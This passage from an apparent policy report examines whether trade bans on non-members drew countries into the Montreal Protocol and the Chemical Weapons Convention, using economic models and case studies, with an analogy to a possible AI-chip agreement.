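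Barrett argues that Montreal's threat was credible because the ban protected members from industry relocating to outsiders. In the example, suppose each member would lose 0.8 through relocation if trade with the outsider stayed open. With a ban, each member would lose 0.5 in trade but avoid losing the 0.8, so members would want to impose it even if the outsider never joined. Members of an AI agreement might have a similar motive for banning chip sales to outsiders, since training runs could relocate too.

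The steel dispute of 2002 and 2003, which Barrett describes, shows a threat working outside environmental policy. The United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) found that they broke its rules. The European Union could then impose its own tariffs in response. It planned to target politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, which had been closely contested in the 2000 presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start.

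The Kyoto Protocol's trade penalty was a weak threat. Members could suspend a country's right to trade emission permits if it missed its target. But suspending a large seller would have raised the price of permits for every buyer, and suspending a large buyer would have lowered it for every seller. In either case, some members that had met their targets would have lost money, so they had a reason to oppose the penalty.

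More severe penalties also tend to be less credible, because they cost more to impose. Barrett concludes from this in his 1999 article that cooperation is often hardest where the world would gain most from it, because the temptation to free ride is then so strong that only a very costly penalty would overcome it.

The threat must also apply to members that break their promises, or a country could join, keep its trade and ignore the treaty's limits. Barrett considers this an easier problem than getting countries to join. The worst a member is likely to do is behave as if it had never joined, so a penalty large enough to prevent that will also prevent smaller violations. He reports that when Russia threatened to miss its obligations under the Montreal Protocol, the other parties made a largely implicit threat to restrict its trade, and it worked.

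### Models in which a ban fails

In the worked example, trade with any partner is worth the same amount and members always have something to sell each other. Eichner and Pethig tested what happens when trade depends on how countries differ. In their model, ten countries in two groups of five trade fuel and a consumer good and tax their own carbon emissions. Nine have signed a climate treaty that bans all trade with non-members, and the tenth must decide whether to join.

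They compared this country's choice under free trade with its choice under an embargo. An embargo is effective if the country joins only because of it, unnecessary if the country would have joined anyway, and ineffective if the country stays out either way. It can also be counterproductive, if the country would have joined under free trade but stays out under the embargo.

When the two groups differed only in how much climate change harmed them, the embargo never helped and was sometimes counterproductive. If all ten countries are identical, members have nothing to trade with each other, and the only trade is between the nine members and the outsider. An embargo ends that trade, but joining would not give the outsider any other trade. In these cases, a country that stays out is better off under the embargo than under free trade.

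The results were more favourable when the groups differed in their demand for fuel, because members then had a reason to trade among themselves. In one set of simulations, Eichner and Pethig fixed one group's demand parameter at 100 and varied the other's. The embargo was effective when the other's was between about 68 and 84 or between about 119 and 148. It was ineffective if the groups were more alike than this, and unnecessary if they differed more.

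However, whenever the embargo was effective, at least one group of members lost by imposing it, so the threat was not credible. Payments from members that gained to members that lost solved this problem in only a small range of cases. The paper also summarises a 1999 model by Barrett, which similarly found that a ban was effective but not credible.

These findings apply less directly to a ban on a short list of goods. Eichner and Pethig's embargo stops all trade, which makes it expensive for members. A ban limited to CFCs or AI chips would cost most members much less, and it would also cost most outsiders less unless the listed goods were very important to them. The findings also come from simulations with particular parameter values, because the model was too complicated to solve in general.

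Sanctions can also fail if outsiders retaliate. Earlier studies had found that small penalties could be very effective. In one cited by Hagen and Schneider, Lessmann and colleagues (2009) found that members could bring every country into a climate treaty with import tariffs of 1.5 to 4 per cent. But outsiders in that model could not impose tariffs in return. Hagen and Schneider allowed them to retaliate at the same rate.

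A low tariff can benefit a large importing country, because it pushes down the price that foreign sellers receive. It costs those sellers more than the importer gains. Let β be a country's gain from taxing one other country's goods, and ζ (zeta) its loss when one other country taxes its own. With N countries and k members, each member faces tariffs from N − k outsiders. If it left, it would face tariffs from the k − 1 remaining members instead. The tariffs on both sides therefore change its incentive to remain a member by

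(ζ − β)(2k − N − 1).

Since ζ is larger than β, this is positive only when k is above (N + 1)/2. With 21 countries, sanctions and retaliation weaken any group of fewer than 11 members and strengthen any group of more than 11. The ban in the worked example also cuts the two sides off from each other. Its threshold would be 11 members too if joining cost nothing, but the net cost of 3 raises it to 14.

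Hagen and Schneider then used a detailed model of the world economy with 15 regions and checked all 32,767 possible groups of members. They varied the tariff from 1 to 10 per cent and the damage done by a tonne of carbon dioxide from $12.50 to $100. Without retaliation, a high enough tariff led every region to join. A 1 per cent tariff was enough when the damage was $12.50 a tonne, but it took 10 per cent when the damage was $100.

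With retaliation, full membership was still possible in many cases, but a world with no members was now stable in every case. At $25 a tonne and a 2 per cent tariff, starting a group alone would have cost any of the four largest economies money, from about $10 billion for the United States to about $30 billion for China. A group usually needed well over half of world GDP to grow. In most scenarios, a smaller group that was stable without sanctions would have broken up if sanctions were added.

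In the published version of the study, Hagen and Schneider (2021) add that sanctions can leave the world worse off even if they enlarge the group, because the damage to trade can outweigh the environmental gain. In a summary of the study, they call both Europe and the United States indispensable to a climate club that uses trade sanctions.

Their tariffs cover all goods, so the exact thresholds do not apply to a narrower ban. Starting too early would still be dangerous, and an outsider that loses access to chips could retaliate by restricting exports of something else. Barrett (2011), in *Rethinking Climate Change Governance and its Relationship to the World Trading System*, warns that trade restrictions imposed by one country or a small group are likely to provoke retaliation and could start a trade war. He still thinks an effective climate treaty may need trade restrictions.

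### Five conditions to test on real cases

The theory suggests that a trade ban can bring in a reluctant government if five conditions hold:

- Members control most of the supply of the banned goods, or most of the demand for them. The worked example counts countries because they are all equal. In a real market, a few large producers could be enough for a ban on sales to outsiders, and a few large buyers for a ban on purchases from them.
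- Outsiders lack good substitutes. Suppose that an outsider in the example could replace half the value of the trade it lost by making the goods itself. The tipping point would rise from 13 to 18. If it could replace more than 70 per cent, it would stay out even when all 20 others had joined.
- Members can detect evasion. Smuggled goods have the same effect on the calculation as substitutes, because an outsider that can smuggle in half of what it needs loses only half as much. Members that secretly sell to outsiders also weaken the case for other members to give up their own sales.
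- Outsiders believe the threat. They are more likely to do so if the ban protects members from relocation, or if it costs members little compared with what it costs the outsider.
- Staying out is not worth more than the trade. In the example, the last outsider would gain 7 by joining. If staying out also gave it a military or technological advantage worth more than 7, it would stay out even if the other four conditions held. A government might value a stock of nerve gas or a stolen AI model that highly.

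## Did the trade ban bring countries into the Montreal Protocol?

The trade ban seems to have been decisive for South Korea, but it did not bring in India or China, which held out for money. Most other developing countries joined only after June 1990, when the parties agreed in London to create the Multilateral Fund and widen the ban. Because both changes came at once, we cannot tell from the timing which mattered more. Statistical studies suggest that trade ties sped up ratification, though by months rather than years.

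### What the negotiators wanted

Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, wrote in his book *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the ban was meant to encourage as many countries as possible to take part, by denying countries outside the treaty a competitive advantage and discouraging CFC makers from moving to them. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic*, a statistical study of 647 environmental treaties, quotes the passage.

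Other negotiators later disagreed about the main aim. Some had wanted above all to maximise membership, while others thought the rules were meant mainly to stop the industry from moving and that higher membership was a side effect.

If the main aim was to prevent relocation, the ban could have succeeded without persuading any government to join. The OECD found very few documented cases of companies moving production abroad to escape the Protocol's limits. But this is weak evidence that the ban worked, because companies had fewer places to go as membership grew, whatever made governments join. A new CFC plant in a non-party state would also have been a doubtful investment when the largest markets were about to stop using CFCs.

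### How membership grew

The ban was in the 1987 text, so governments had more than two years' notice before members stopped importing CFCs from non-members in January 1990. The table below shows the growth in membership alongside the main steps in the ban and the Fund.

| Date | Trade ban | Payments | Membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1987 | Part of the agreed text | None | Treaty opens for signature |
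| January 1989 | Protocol takes effect | None | About 30 members |
| January 1990 | Members stop importing the main CFCs and halons from outsiders | None | Very few developing countries apart from Mexico |
| June 1990 | Parties agree to end exports to outsiders | Parties agree to create the Fund | Rapid growth begins |
| 1991 | Parties adopt the list of banned products | First three-year budget begins | China joins |
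| 1992 | The product list takes effect | Parties formally establish the Fund | South Korea and India join |
| 1993 | Exports to outsiders end; product ban begins | Last year of the first budget | Growth continues |
| September 1997 | Trade in most listed chemicals with outsiders has ended | Budget for 1997–99 agreed | 163 members |
| September 2009 | No outsiders left for the original CFCs and halons | Fund continues | Every UN member |

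*An International Climate Success Story*, from the Climate Leadership Council, concludes from this growth that a treaty can begin with a group of key countries, including the main producers, and expand later. It lists 46 initial ratifications, but 46 is the number of countries that signed.

The slow start may not show that the ban needed money to work, because the 1987 ban was much milder for a typical developing country than the one agreed in London. Under the original text, a country outside the Protocol lost the right to sell CFCs to members, which mattered little if it made none, and it could still buy CFCs from developed members. Only the London Amendment threatened to cut off its supply, from 1993. The OECD does credit the money, arguing that the ban and the ten-year grace period were not enough to attract most developing countries and that participation grew quickly once the Fund existed.

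The early years are therefore weak evidence of how developing countries would have responded to a full ban without payments. The growth in membership after 1990 can't be credited to the Fund alone either, because governments deciding whether to join in 1991 or 1992 had both a new offer of payments and a new threat of trade restrictions to consider. The decisions of individual countries are better evidence, because some had much more to gain from the payments than from avoiding the restrictions, or vice versa.

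### South Korea

South Korea was well placed to withstand a ban on buying CFCs. Its factories met 36 per cent of its demand for ozone-depleting chemicals in 1989 and 52 per cent in 1990. At that pace it could probably have become self-sufficient, according to the OECD. Joining also looked expensive, because early estimates of Korean industry's costs of adapting were far higher than the sum the country could expect from the Fund.

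South Korea's exports made it vulnerable to the trade ban. In 1989, it exported electronics worth $13.5 billion, mainly to the United States and Europe, where the treaty's members could block them. The Multilateral Fund's entire initial budget for 1991 to 1993, $160 million for all developing countries, was a little over 1 per cent of that amount. South Korea joined the Protocol in 1992.

Most of this trade was never subject to a ban. The 1991 product list left out circuit boards that manufacturers had merely cleaned with CFCs, and in 1993 the parties gave up the idea of banning such goods. South Korea could not have known when it joined that they would give it up. If the government joined mainly to protect its electronics exports, it gave way to a threat that the parties later found impractical to carry out.

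The OECD lists several other reasons for joining the Protocol that South Korea shared with other countries: public concern about the ozone layer, the prospect of financial help, technical cooperation on substitutes, the grace period and pressure from suppliers that wanted to keep exporting to South Korea. Large multinational companies had also made clear that they would replace ozone-depleting chemicals with newer technology, so Korean suppliers might have had to change their methods even if their government had stayed out.

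Money is the least convincing of these explanations. South Korea counted as a developing country when it joined, but lost that status because it consumed more than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person. It regained the status in 1994 and accepted the parties' request that countries in this position not draw on the Fund. South Korea accepted this after joining in 1992, so it does not show what the government hoped for when it joined. But the gap between expected payments and expected costs was already known by then.

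The grace period is a more serious objection. South Korea's consumption of the main CFCs and halons, weighted by the harm each does to ozone, rose from 11,500 tonnes in 1986 to 13,100 in 1994, so membership had not yet forced it to use less than before the treaty. A government that feared for its exports could protect them at once by joining and put off most of the cost. Korea's decision is therefore a less severe test of the ban than the size of its CFC industry suggests.

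The OECD bases its account on what South Korea stood to lose and on other writers' studies of the country's accession. It does not quote a Korean official or a cabinet paper giving the reason for joining. Still, the case is good evidence that the ban brought countries in, because the usual alternative explanation is money from the Fund, and the Fund offered too little to cover South Korea's costs.

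### India and China

India and China had nearly 40 per cent of the world's people but used little of the chemicals. In 1986, China consumed 46,600 tonnes of the main CFCs and halons, India consumed 2,390 tonnes, and the United States consumed 364,000 tonnes. That was about 0.04 kilograms per person in China and 1.5 in the United States. As incomes rose, hundreds of millions of Indian and Chinese households would be able to buy their first refrigerator. If those refrigerators used CFCs, the two countries could eventually cancel out much of what the members had achieved.

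The ban gave members little leverage over either country. The OECD observes that trade restrictions were not enough on their own to persuade countries to join if they had large home markets and could make their own ozone-depleting chemicals. Both governments also had a fairness argument, since rich countries had caused nearly all the damage. They made clear that they would take part only if they received adequate financial help.

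After hard negotiations, the parties met this condition in London in 1990 by agreeing to create the Fund. Its first budget was $160 million for 1991 to 1993, plus another $80 million to cover India and China joining. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The parties later agreed on $510 million for 1994 to 1996 and $540 million for 1997 to 1999.

The Fund also gave the recipients a say in how it spent the money. Its executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from developed ones. It tries to decide by consensus, but if it has to vote, a decision needs two-thirds of each group, so neither the donors nor the recipients can impose a project on the other.

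An extra $80 million over three years was a small price for bringing in two countries with about two billion people. *Who will win the ozone game?* argues that developing countries had a fairly strong bargaining position over payments and did not exploit it. They may have held back partly because they wanted to keep their trade, in which case the ban reduced what donors had to pay. Developing countries may equally have underestimated their costs, or expected larger payments later, which they did receive.

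China also had a commercial reason to move away from CFCs, because foreign buyers were turning away from refrigerators that used them. Its refrigerator exports fell by 58 per cent between 1988 and 1991, while Chinese companies that had switched to CFC-free technology exported more. The Protocol's ban on importing refrigerators from non-parties did not start until 1993, when China was already a party, so it did not cause this shift. The OECD reports that the exporters' experience helped persuade China to bring forward its phase-out of CFCs and halons by five years, to 2005.

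Joining the protocol did not immediately reduce consumption in China or India. China's consumption had almost doubled by 1994, to 90,900 tonnes, and India's had almost tripled, to 7,000. Both increases were lawful because the first limit on CFCs for developing countries was a freeze in 1999. The promise of compensation even led some countries to rapidly acquire new capacity to make the chemicals so that they would qualify for larger payments.

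### The smaller countries

The OECD combines the two explanations. In its account, the Fund brought in India and China, which left the non-party market so small that the trade ban made joining the better choice for nearly every other government. In terms of the theory described earlier, payments to two large countries helped push membership past the tipping point. The OECD also concedes that it is impossible to separate the effects of the various incentives.

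Its sequence makes economic sense. Consider a country that made no CFCs and imported all it used. If it stayed out of the Protocol, its lawful supply from members would end in 1993. If it joined, it could keep buying CFCs throughout the grace period, and developed members were allowed to make extra to supply such countries. Joining was the better choice even for a government that did not care about ozone, unless it could buy enough from the few countries still outside.

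But the same country could also expect help from the Fund. By 1997, the UN's environment programme had helped 75 countries with national plans for replacing the chemicals, and the UN's industrial development organisation had projects in 58. A small importer therefore had two reasons to join, and either might have been enough. Isolating the ban's effect would require looking at countries that faced the ban but could not draw on the Fund.

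Russia and other former communist countries come closer to this. They did not qualify as developing countries under the Protocol, so the Fund could not pay them. But they too were offered money, by a separate international fund called the Global Environment Facility. By 1997 it had approved nearly $120 million for projects in 11 countries. Six more projects were almost ready, and others were to follow once the remaining eligible countries had joined the Protocol.

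The OECD counted 24 countries still outside the Protocol in 1997, with about 120 million people between them. None was a significant producer or consumer of the chemicals, and most were newly formed states or countries at war. They do not look like determined free riders. Their governments may have had more urgent work than ratifying an ozone treaty, and neither a trade ban nor a grant could quickly have changed that.

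The interests of some manufacturers may also help explain why membership spread. Manufacturers were divided, and some, including large American companies, already had expertise and patents in the next generation of chemicals. Rabe (2026) explains that these companies saw an advantage in a treaty that would speed up the worldwide use of their products through trade restrictions and subsidies. DuPont, the main US producer of CFCs, announced in October 1986 that substitutes could be on the market in volume within five years, given the right incentives.

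The substitutes then proved cheaper and quicker to develop than almost anyone had expected. Some electronics companies saved money by redesigning their processes so that circuit boards needed less cleaning or none. Of 60 developing countries with approved national plans in 1995, 46 had committed to finishing the phase-out before their 2010 deadline. The treaty became easier to join as replacing the chemicals became cheaper. The ban may also have contributed to this by warning manufacturers that CFCs had a limited future.

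### Taiwan

Taiwan could not join the Protocol because it is not a member of the United Nations and most governments do not recognise it as a state, but it followed the Protocol's limits anyway. Neither money nor the benefits of membership can explain this, because Taiwan could not draw on the Multilateral Fund or vote at meetings of the parties.

The trade ban is a plausible explanation. Like South Korea, Taiwan had a large electronics industry that exported to the treaty's members, and the ban spared outsiders that could show they complied. Taiwan's manufacturers also had foreign customers who were giving up CFCs anyway, so the case does not prove that the ban was the cause. Still, it suggests that a trade ban can influence an outsider's conduct without adding members, an effect that a study counting only ratifications would miss.

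### Studies of who ratified, and when

Economists have tried to measure these influences by comparing many countries at once. The most sceptical work on Montreal is *Why Cooperate? Public Goods, Economic Power, and the Montreal Protocol* (2003), Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg's analysis of countries' decisions to ratify. It disputes the claim that the trade rules made membership more attractive. *The Participation Dilemma*, a survey by Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa of research on why countries ratify environmental treaties, reports that the 2003 results also point to weak incentives to free ride on the Protocol.

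These two findings are consistent, because a government that gains from joining even when outsiders keep their trade doesn't need a ban to persuade it. Such a gain is most plausible for a large, rich country. The United States used a third of the world's CFCs in 1987, so its own cuts noticeably affected its exposure to ultraviolet radiation. Dutch and American researchers later estimated that, without any controls, there would be about 6,500 more cases of skin cancer a year for every million Americans in 2100 than under the Protocol as amended in 1992. A small country that used few CFCs could not affect its own skin cancer rate by joining, so it should have been much more tempted to free ride.

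A study by Neumayer (2002) supports the view that the ban brought countries into the protocol. Neumayer tested whether countries that traded more were more likely to take part in six environmental treaties, using data on 175 countries. They were more likely to take part in the Montreal Protocol, the convention on trade in endangered species and the Rotterdam Convention on hazardous chemicals, all of which restrict trade. The level of trade had no statistically significant effect on participation in the Kyoto Protocol, the Convention on Biological Diversity or the Cartagena Protocol on genetically modified organisms.

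This is roughly the pattern one would expect if trading countries joined to protect their trade. If they were simply more cooperative, they should have been more likely to join all six treaties. But the Cartagena Protocol does not fit this pattern neatly, because it also restricts trade by requiring exporters of living modified organisms to obtain the importing country's consent. Six treaties are too few to show whether this exception matters.

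Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, looked at timing. In this model, every government that has not yet ratified decides in each period whether to join now or wait. The net benefit of membership grows over time, and it can also depend on who else has joined. Other countries' ratifications can affect a government in two opposite ways:

- They can make joining less attractive, because the others' cuts already protect the ozone layer. Ratifications are then strategic substitutes, and each one delays the next. This is what free riding would produce.
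- They can make joining more attractive, for example because an outsider loses another trading partner. Ratifications are then strategic complements, and each one speeds up the next. This is what a trade ban would produce.

Wagner estimated the direction and size of this effect from when countries ratified the Montreal Protocol. Wagner then ran counterfactual experiments, in which a researcher changes part of the fitted model, such as the influence of trading partners, and recalculates when countries would have ratified.

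Ratification by some countries strongly encouraged others to ratify. According to Bellelli and colleagues, this effect shortened the time to ratification by an average of 12 per cent, or 208 days, which implies that countries would otherwise have taken a little under five years. Wagner considered three explanations: trade and economic dependence, links to other issues and a country's reputation, and a sense of fairness. Trade appeared to be the most important, shortening the time by 11 per cent, or around six months.

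The direction of the result is evidence against simple free riding and for an effect of the ban. The average effect is modest, though the ban may have had a large effect on a few countries and none on the rest. The method is also better at explaining when countries joined than whether they would ever have joined. In the model, the benefit of membership keeps rising, so a reluctant country will tend to join eventually, even without pressure from its trading partners.

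The ban's effect is also hard to isolate because all countries faced the same treaty with the same ban, so there is no version without a ban for comparison. A government may follow its trading partners into the treaty because it fears losing their markets, but it may also do so because it hears from them that the new chemicals work, or because its companies already have to meet their standards.

Countries also follow each other into treaties that have no trade bans. In an earlier study of more than 200 environmental treaties, Bellelli, Scarpa and Aftab found that a country's probability of ratifying rose by as much as 80 per cent if all its neighbours had ratified. Other research in their survey found the same tendency among countries with similar incomes. Rapid growth in a treaty's membership therefore does not prove that a trade ban caused it.

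Werth, Russo and Sanches (2024), in *Bandwagon Effects in International Environmental Agreements*, extended this kind of analysis to global environmental treaties in general, using ratification dates from 1980 to 2020. Their model allows for differences between countries, lets countries leave as well as join, and makes each government uncertain about how much it will gain when others ratify. They used it to estimate whether one country's ratification encourages or discourages others. They then ran counterfactual experiments, which show how mechanisms that make ratifications reinforce each other can bring all countries into a treaty sooner, and how much the world gains. A trade ban is one such mechanism, but the experiments concern what a treaty could achieve and do not isolate the effect of Montreal's ban.

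Research on the Protocol's amendments gives some further support to the idea that trade affects ratification. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023), in *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, studied regional trade agreements, which lower trade barriers among their members. They identified 44 that required members to control ozone-depleting chemicals or comply with the Montreal Protocol. The first, in 1994, were the North American Free Trade Agreement and an agreement among eastern and southern African countries. Countries that had joined more trade agreements ratified the ozone amendments faster, especially if the agreements contained an ozone clause.

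Lundberg and colleagues suggest that governments hurried to ratify to protect their gains from freer trade. Breaching an ozone clause in a trade agreement could put at risk trade in a much wider range of goods than the Protocol's own ban, which covers only the chemicals and a few products. But the clauses restrained the use of ozone-depleting chemicals even when the agreement provided no way to enforce them, so fear of losing trade cannot be the whole explanation. The countries studied had also already joined the Protocol, so the study shows how trade agreements can deepen an existing commitment.

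### Comparing 647 treaties

Montreal is only one treaty, so another approach is to test whether treaties with trade rules generally attract more members. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* compares 647 environmental treaties concluded between 1945 and 2015. It distinguishes 48 types of trade-related provision: 28 that restrict trade or other economic activity, such as a ban on importing hazardous waste, and 20 that make trade easier. As its outcome, it counts the countries that joined each treaty after it took effect, which for Montreal is 151.

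The study uses Poisson regression, a standard method for explaining counts. In simplified form, the equation is

log(expected accessions) = α + β × restrictive provisions + other factors.

The basic version also includes the number of provisions that make trade easier, the treaty's age and its length in words, a proxy for how ambitious it is. Because the left side is a logarithm, each additional restrictive provision multiplies the expected number of accessions by e^β. The estimate of β is 0.140, so each additional restrictive provision is associated with about 15 per cent more accessions (e^0.140 ≈ 1.15). The standard error of 0.047 gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 26 per cent.

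For a treaty of average age and length with no trade provisions, the equation predicts between six and seven later members. One provision restricting trade raises the prediction by about one, and five double it. Provisions that make trade easier are not clearly associated with accessions. The study suggests that governments may react more strongly to a threatened loss than to a possible gain of the same size.

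Payments are also strongly associated with countries joining. With the degree of trade restriction held constant, treaties with a funding mechanism gained about two and a half times as many later members as treaties without one, and treaties that offered technical assistance gained about 85 per cent more. These figures do not mean that money works better than trade rules, because they compare a whole fund with a single trade provision. Several earlier studies surveyed by Bellelli and colleagues also found that financial or technical help makes ratification more likely.

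A correlation between trade provisions and membership across treaties cannot show that the provisions cause countries to join, because negotiators do not include them at random. For example, a treaty on a chemical that every country buys is more likely to contain trade rules than a treaty on a river that flows through four countries, because the chemical is traded. It is also likely to gain more members, because it concerns every country. Trade rules and high membership would therefore go together even if the rules had persuaded no country to join.

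The study tries to deal with this by taking each treaty's subject into account, using an index of trade restriction that runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to rules on trade with non-parties. The association weakens somewhat, with the coefficient falling from 2.53 to 2.09. But treaties on the same subject can differ in how many countries could sensibly join them. Bellelli and colleagues criticise most large studies of ratification for assuming that every country can join every treaty, including regional ones.

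Controlling for the number of founding members changes the result more. The coefficient falls to 1.04, about 60 per cent below the original estimate, and is only weakly significant. A treaty that starts with many countries may attract others because of its size, and may also be more likely to contain trade restrictions. The study acknowledges that it cannot isolate the restrictions' own effect on membership in such cases.

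The restrictive provisions it counts also include much more than trade bans on non-parties. Of the treaties it covers, 618 restrict the extraction of natural resources, while only 23 regulate imports from non-parties and 32 regulate exports to them. The estimate of 15 per cent is thus an average over many kinds of rule, most of which do not treat outsiders differently from members. It could be too high or too low for a ban like Montreal's.

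The study's fishing example is closer to what happened in South Korea. Members of the Atlantic tuna convention restricted imports of tuna caught by ships registered in non-member countries. The ships' owners lobbied their governments to join so that they could sell in members' markets again. Belize, Honduras, Panama, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Sierra Leone reformed their fishing practices and became members. This lobbying is better evidence that trade restrictions led countries to join than a correlation across hundreds of treaties.

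### CFC smuggling

By the mid-1990s, the main way around the Protocol's controls was illegal trade through its own members. The OECD gives an estimate of about 20,000 tonnes a year for illegal trade in the controlled chemicals. For comparison, South Korea's consumption of the main CFCs and halons in 1994 was 13,100 tonnes, weighted for harm to ozone. *The Economist* reported in 1997 that, for a time, cocaine was the only contraband in Miami with a higher street value than CFCs.

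Smuggling grew out of the different deadlines for rich and poor members. Developed countries stopped producing CFCs for most domestic uses at the end of 1995, but people there still owned millions of refrigerators and car air conditioners that needed refilling. Substitutes cost more than CFCs, and much more than smuggled CFCs. Developing members could lawfully go on making CFCs, and developed members could still produce some for export to them. Smugglers therefore had plenty of supply and could sell it at a good price in places such as Florida.

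Smugglers could also disguise their shipments as lawful trade. Recycled CFCs did not count against a country's limits, so a trader could evade the limits by labelling new gas as recycled. A customs officer could not detect this from the chemical alone, because new and properly cleaned CFC-12 are the same substance. A cargo declared as passing through a port on its way to a developing country might also never leave.

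The ban on trade with non-parties did not cover shipments between members. Russia, a member, missed its phase-out deadline and was still producing CFCs. In July 1996, it began to limit its exports to developing members and other former Soviet states, partly to curb illegal trade. The parties took note of this and, rather than treat Russia and other members in similar difficulty as outsiders, recommended that international funds look favourably on helping them.

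In 1997, members addressed trade among themselves directly by deciding to require import and export licences and to stop late producers from exporting used CFCs. These decisions did not end illegal production. Lundberg and colleagues cite atmospheric research indicating that China increased its production and use of CFC-11, in violation of its commitments, more than two decades after joining.

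## Did the trade ban bring countries into the Chemical Weapons Convention?

The ban probably helped bring in the United States, where chemical companies that feared losing exports lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty. It may also have led a few governments that had already signed to ratify sooner. It had little visible effect on states that wanted chemical weapons or were using their refusal to join as a bargaining chip. Syria joined in 2013 to avoid air strikes, thirteen years after members stopped trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members, and it kept using chemical weapons after joining. Israel, Egypt and North Korea have never joined.

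### The United States in 1997

The United States helped create the trade ban that later threatened its own companies. Ronald Reagan's government proposed a chemical weapons treaty in 1984, and George H. W. Bush's government signed the finished text in 1993. At a hearing on 15 April 1997, Senator Joe Biden reminded the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that both governments had insisted on trade penalties for countries that did not ratify. The treaty would take effect two weeks later, whether or not the United States ratified it.

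The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented about 190 companies, supported ratification and warned that staying out of the convention could cost the industry $600 million a year. People cited this figure throughout the debate, but not always for the same quantity.

| Date | The association's estimate | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| September 1996 | $600 million a year | Exports of Schedule 2 chemicals |
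| 6 March 1997 | Up to $600 million a year | Export sales |
| 10 March 1997 | At most $227 million | Lost sales |
| 15 April 1997 | $500–600 million | Exports and imports of Schedule 2 chemicals combined |

The 6 March estimate comes from *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention* (Remillard, 1997), and the other three come from the hearing. Jesse Helms, the committee's chairman and a leading opponent of the treaty, asked the association's president, Frederick Webber, why the number kept changing. Webber conceded that the record needed correcting and said that the ban would affect $500–600 million in two-way trade. If exports made up at most $227 million of this, imports came to roughly $270–370 million. Losing those imports would have hurt American companies that used the chemicals, but it would not have been a loss of sales. Eight days later, a senator from Massachusetts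 still gave $600 million a year as the likely loss to exporters, according to the Congressional Record (1997).

Helms also asked who was buying the exports. He said one pesticide, amiton, accounted for more than half of the association's new figure, and most of it went to countries that had not ratified. If so, joining the treaty would put those sales at risk, because a member would have to stop selling amiton to non-parties in 2000, while the treaty does not stop non-parties from trading with each other. Webber did not have the numbers for amiton and promised an analysis, but the printed record of the hearing does not include one. He pointed out that the industry's major trading partners had all signed the treaty.

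The industry exported about $60 billion a year, so even the largest estimated loss, $600 million, would have been only 1 per cent of exports. A loss of $227 million would have been less than 0.4 per cent.

Opponents compared these losses with the cost of joining. Spring (1996), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, estimated that reporting and inspections could directly cost American business up to $200 million a year. If that was right, the trade ban alone did not make ratification worthwhile for the industry, because a company that loses a sale loses only the profit on it. At a profit margin of 10 per cent, losing $227 million in sales would reduce profits by about $23 million, far less than the estimated cost of complying.

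Spring's estimate was probably much too high. He assumed that the rules might apply to more than 7,700 production sites. William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, expected about 2,000 sites to file declarations. More than 90 per cent of them would only have to fill in a three-page form with their location and approximate output. Biden put the number of sites subject to the Schedule 2 rules at fewer than 35.

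The association was also worried about trade that the treaty did not ban. Webber told the committee that the Schedule 2 losses could be "the tip of the iceberg", because Germany had announced new restrictions on trade with non-members from 29 April. Helms doubted that European governments would put up barriers against their own companies' American subsidiaries, and Webber agreed that foreign owners controlled a little under 30 per cent of the association's members. In a letter quoted in the Congressional Record, 53 chemical company chief executives warned that the industry could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in overseas sales and its standing as the world's preferred supplier.

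The industry had other motives besides fear of the ban. It had worked on the treaty for about 20 years and had helped write inspection rules that protected its trade secrets. Will Carpenter, a Monsanto executive who had led much of this work, had told the committee that an effective treaty might lead governments to loosen export controls on the industry's products. Spring suspected the association wanted to sell dangerous chemicals to countries such as Iran. Webber angrily rejected such charges at the hearing and said the industry had long supported strict export controls.

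For many senators, trade was a secondary issue. Chuck Hagel told the hearing that commerce mattered much less to his vote than national security. Opponents argued that nobody could verify the treaty and that dangerous states would ignore it. Supporters could reply that the United States would give up little by joining, because Congress had voted in 1985 to stop producing chemical weapons and begin destroying the stockpile. The day before the vote, Bob Dole, the Republican presidential candidate in 1996, endorsed the treaty with 28 conditions that negotiators from both parties had agreed on.

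The US Senate approved the Convention by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, seven votes more than the required two-thirds. If eight supporters had voted against it, the Senate would have rejected it, so the chemical industry's lobbying may have been decisive. But no one has identified eight senators who voted for it because of exports. The trade ban's clearest effect was to give a powerful industry a reason to argue for a treaty that might otherwise have looked like only a burden on business.

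### Membership before and after the ban

If the ban on Schedule 2 trade led countries to join the convention, more of them should have joined shortly before it began in April 2000, or shortly after it affected them, than at other times. The table below shows how many states had ratified or acceded by several dates.

| Date | What happened | States that had joined |
|---|---|---|
| 29 April 1997 | Convention takes effect | 87 |
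| 29 April 2000 | Ban on Schedule 2 trade with outsiders begins | 135 |
| 30 April 2002 | Ban has applied for two years | 145 |
| End of 2006 | OPCW's membership campaign has run for three years | 181 |
| Mid-2013 | Syria is about to join | 189 |
| September 2015 | Angola joins | 192 |
| August 2025 | Four states remain outside | 193 |

The figure for 2002 is from the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention: Issues for Congress* (2002). Membership grew by 48 in the three years before the ban and by only 10 in the two years after it. This could be because governments hurried to join before they lost any trade, or because their parliaments were slow to ratify the treaty. Remillard reported in March 1997 that 160 countries had signed the treaty but only 65 had ratified it, so almost a hundred governments had already announced that they intended to join when they did not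 yet face any trade restriction.

Stronger evidence comes from the last weeks before the deadline. Azerbaijan ratified on 29 February 2000, according to the Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington. Colombia, Eritrea, Kazakhstan, Malaysia and Yugoslavia also joined between mid-February and 20 April. In total, six countries joined in about ten weeks, compared with eight in the whole of 1999. Four of the six had signed in 1993, so the ban may have given them a reason to ratify after seven years. Still, six is a small number, and some of them may have ratified in those weeks by chance.

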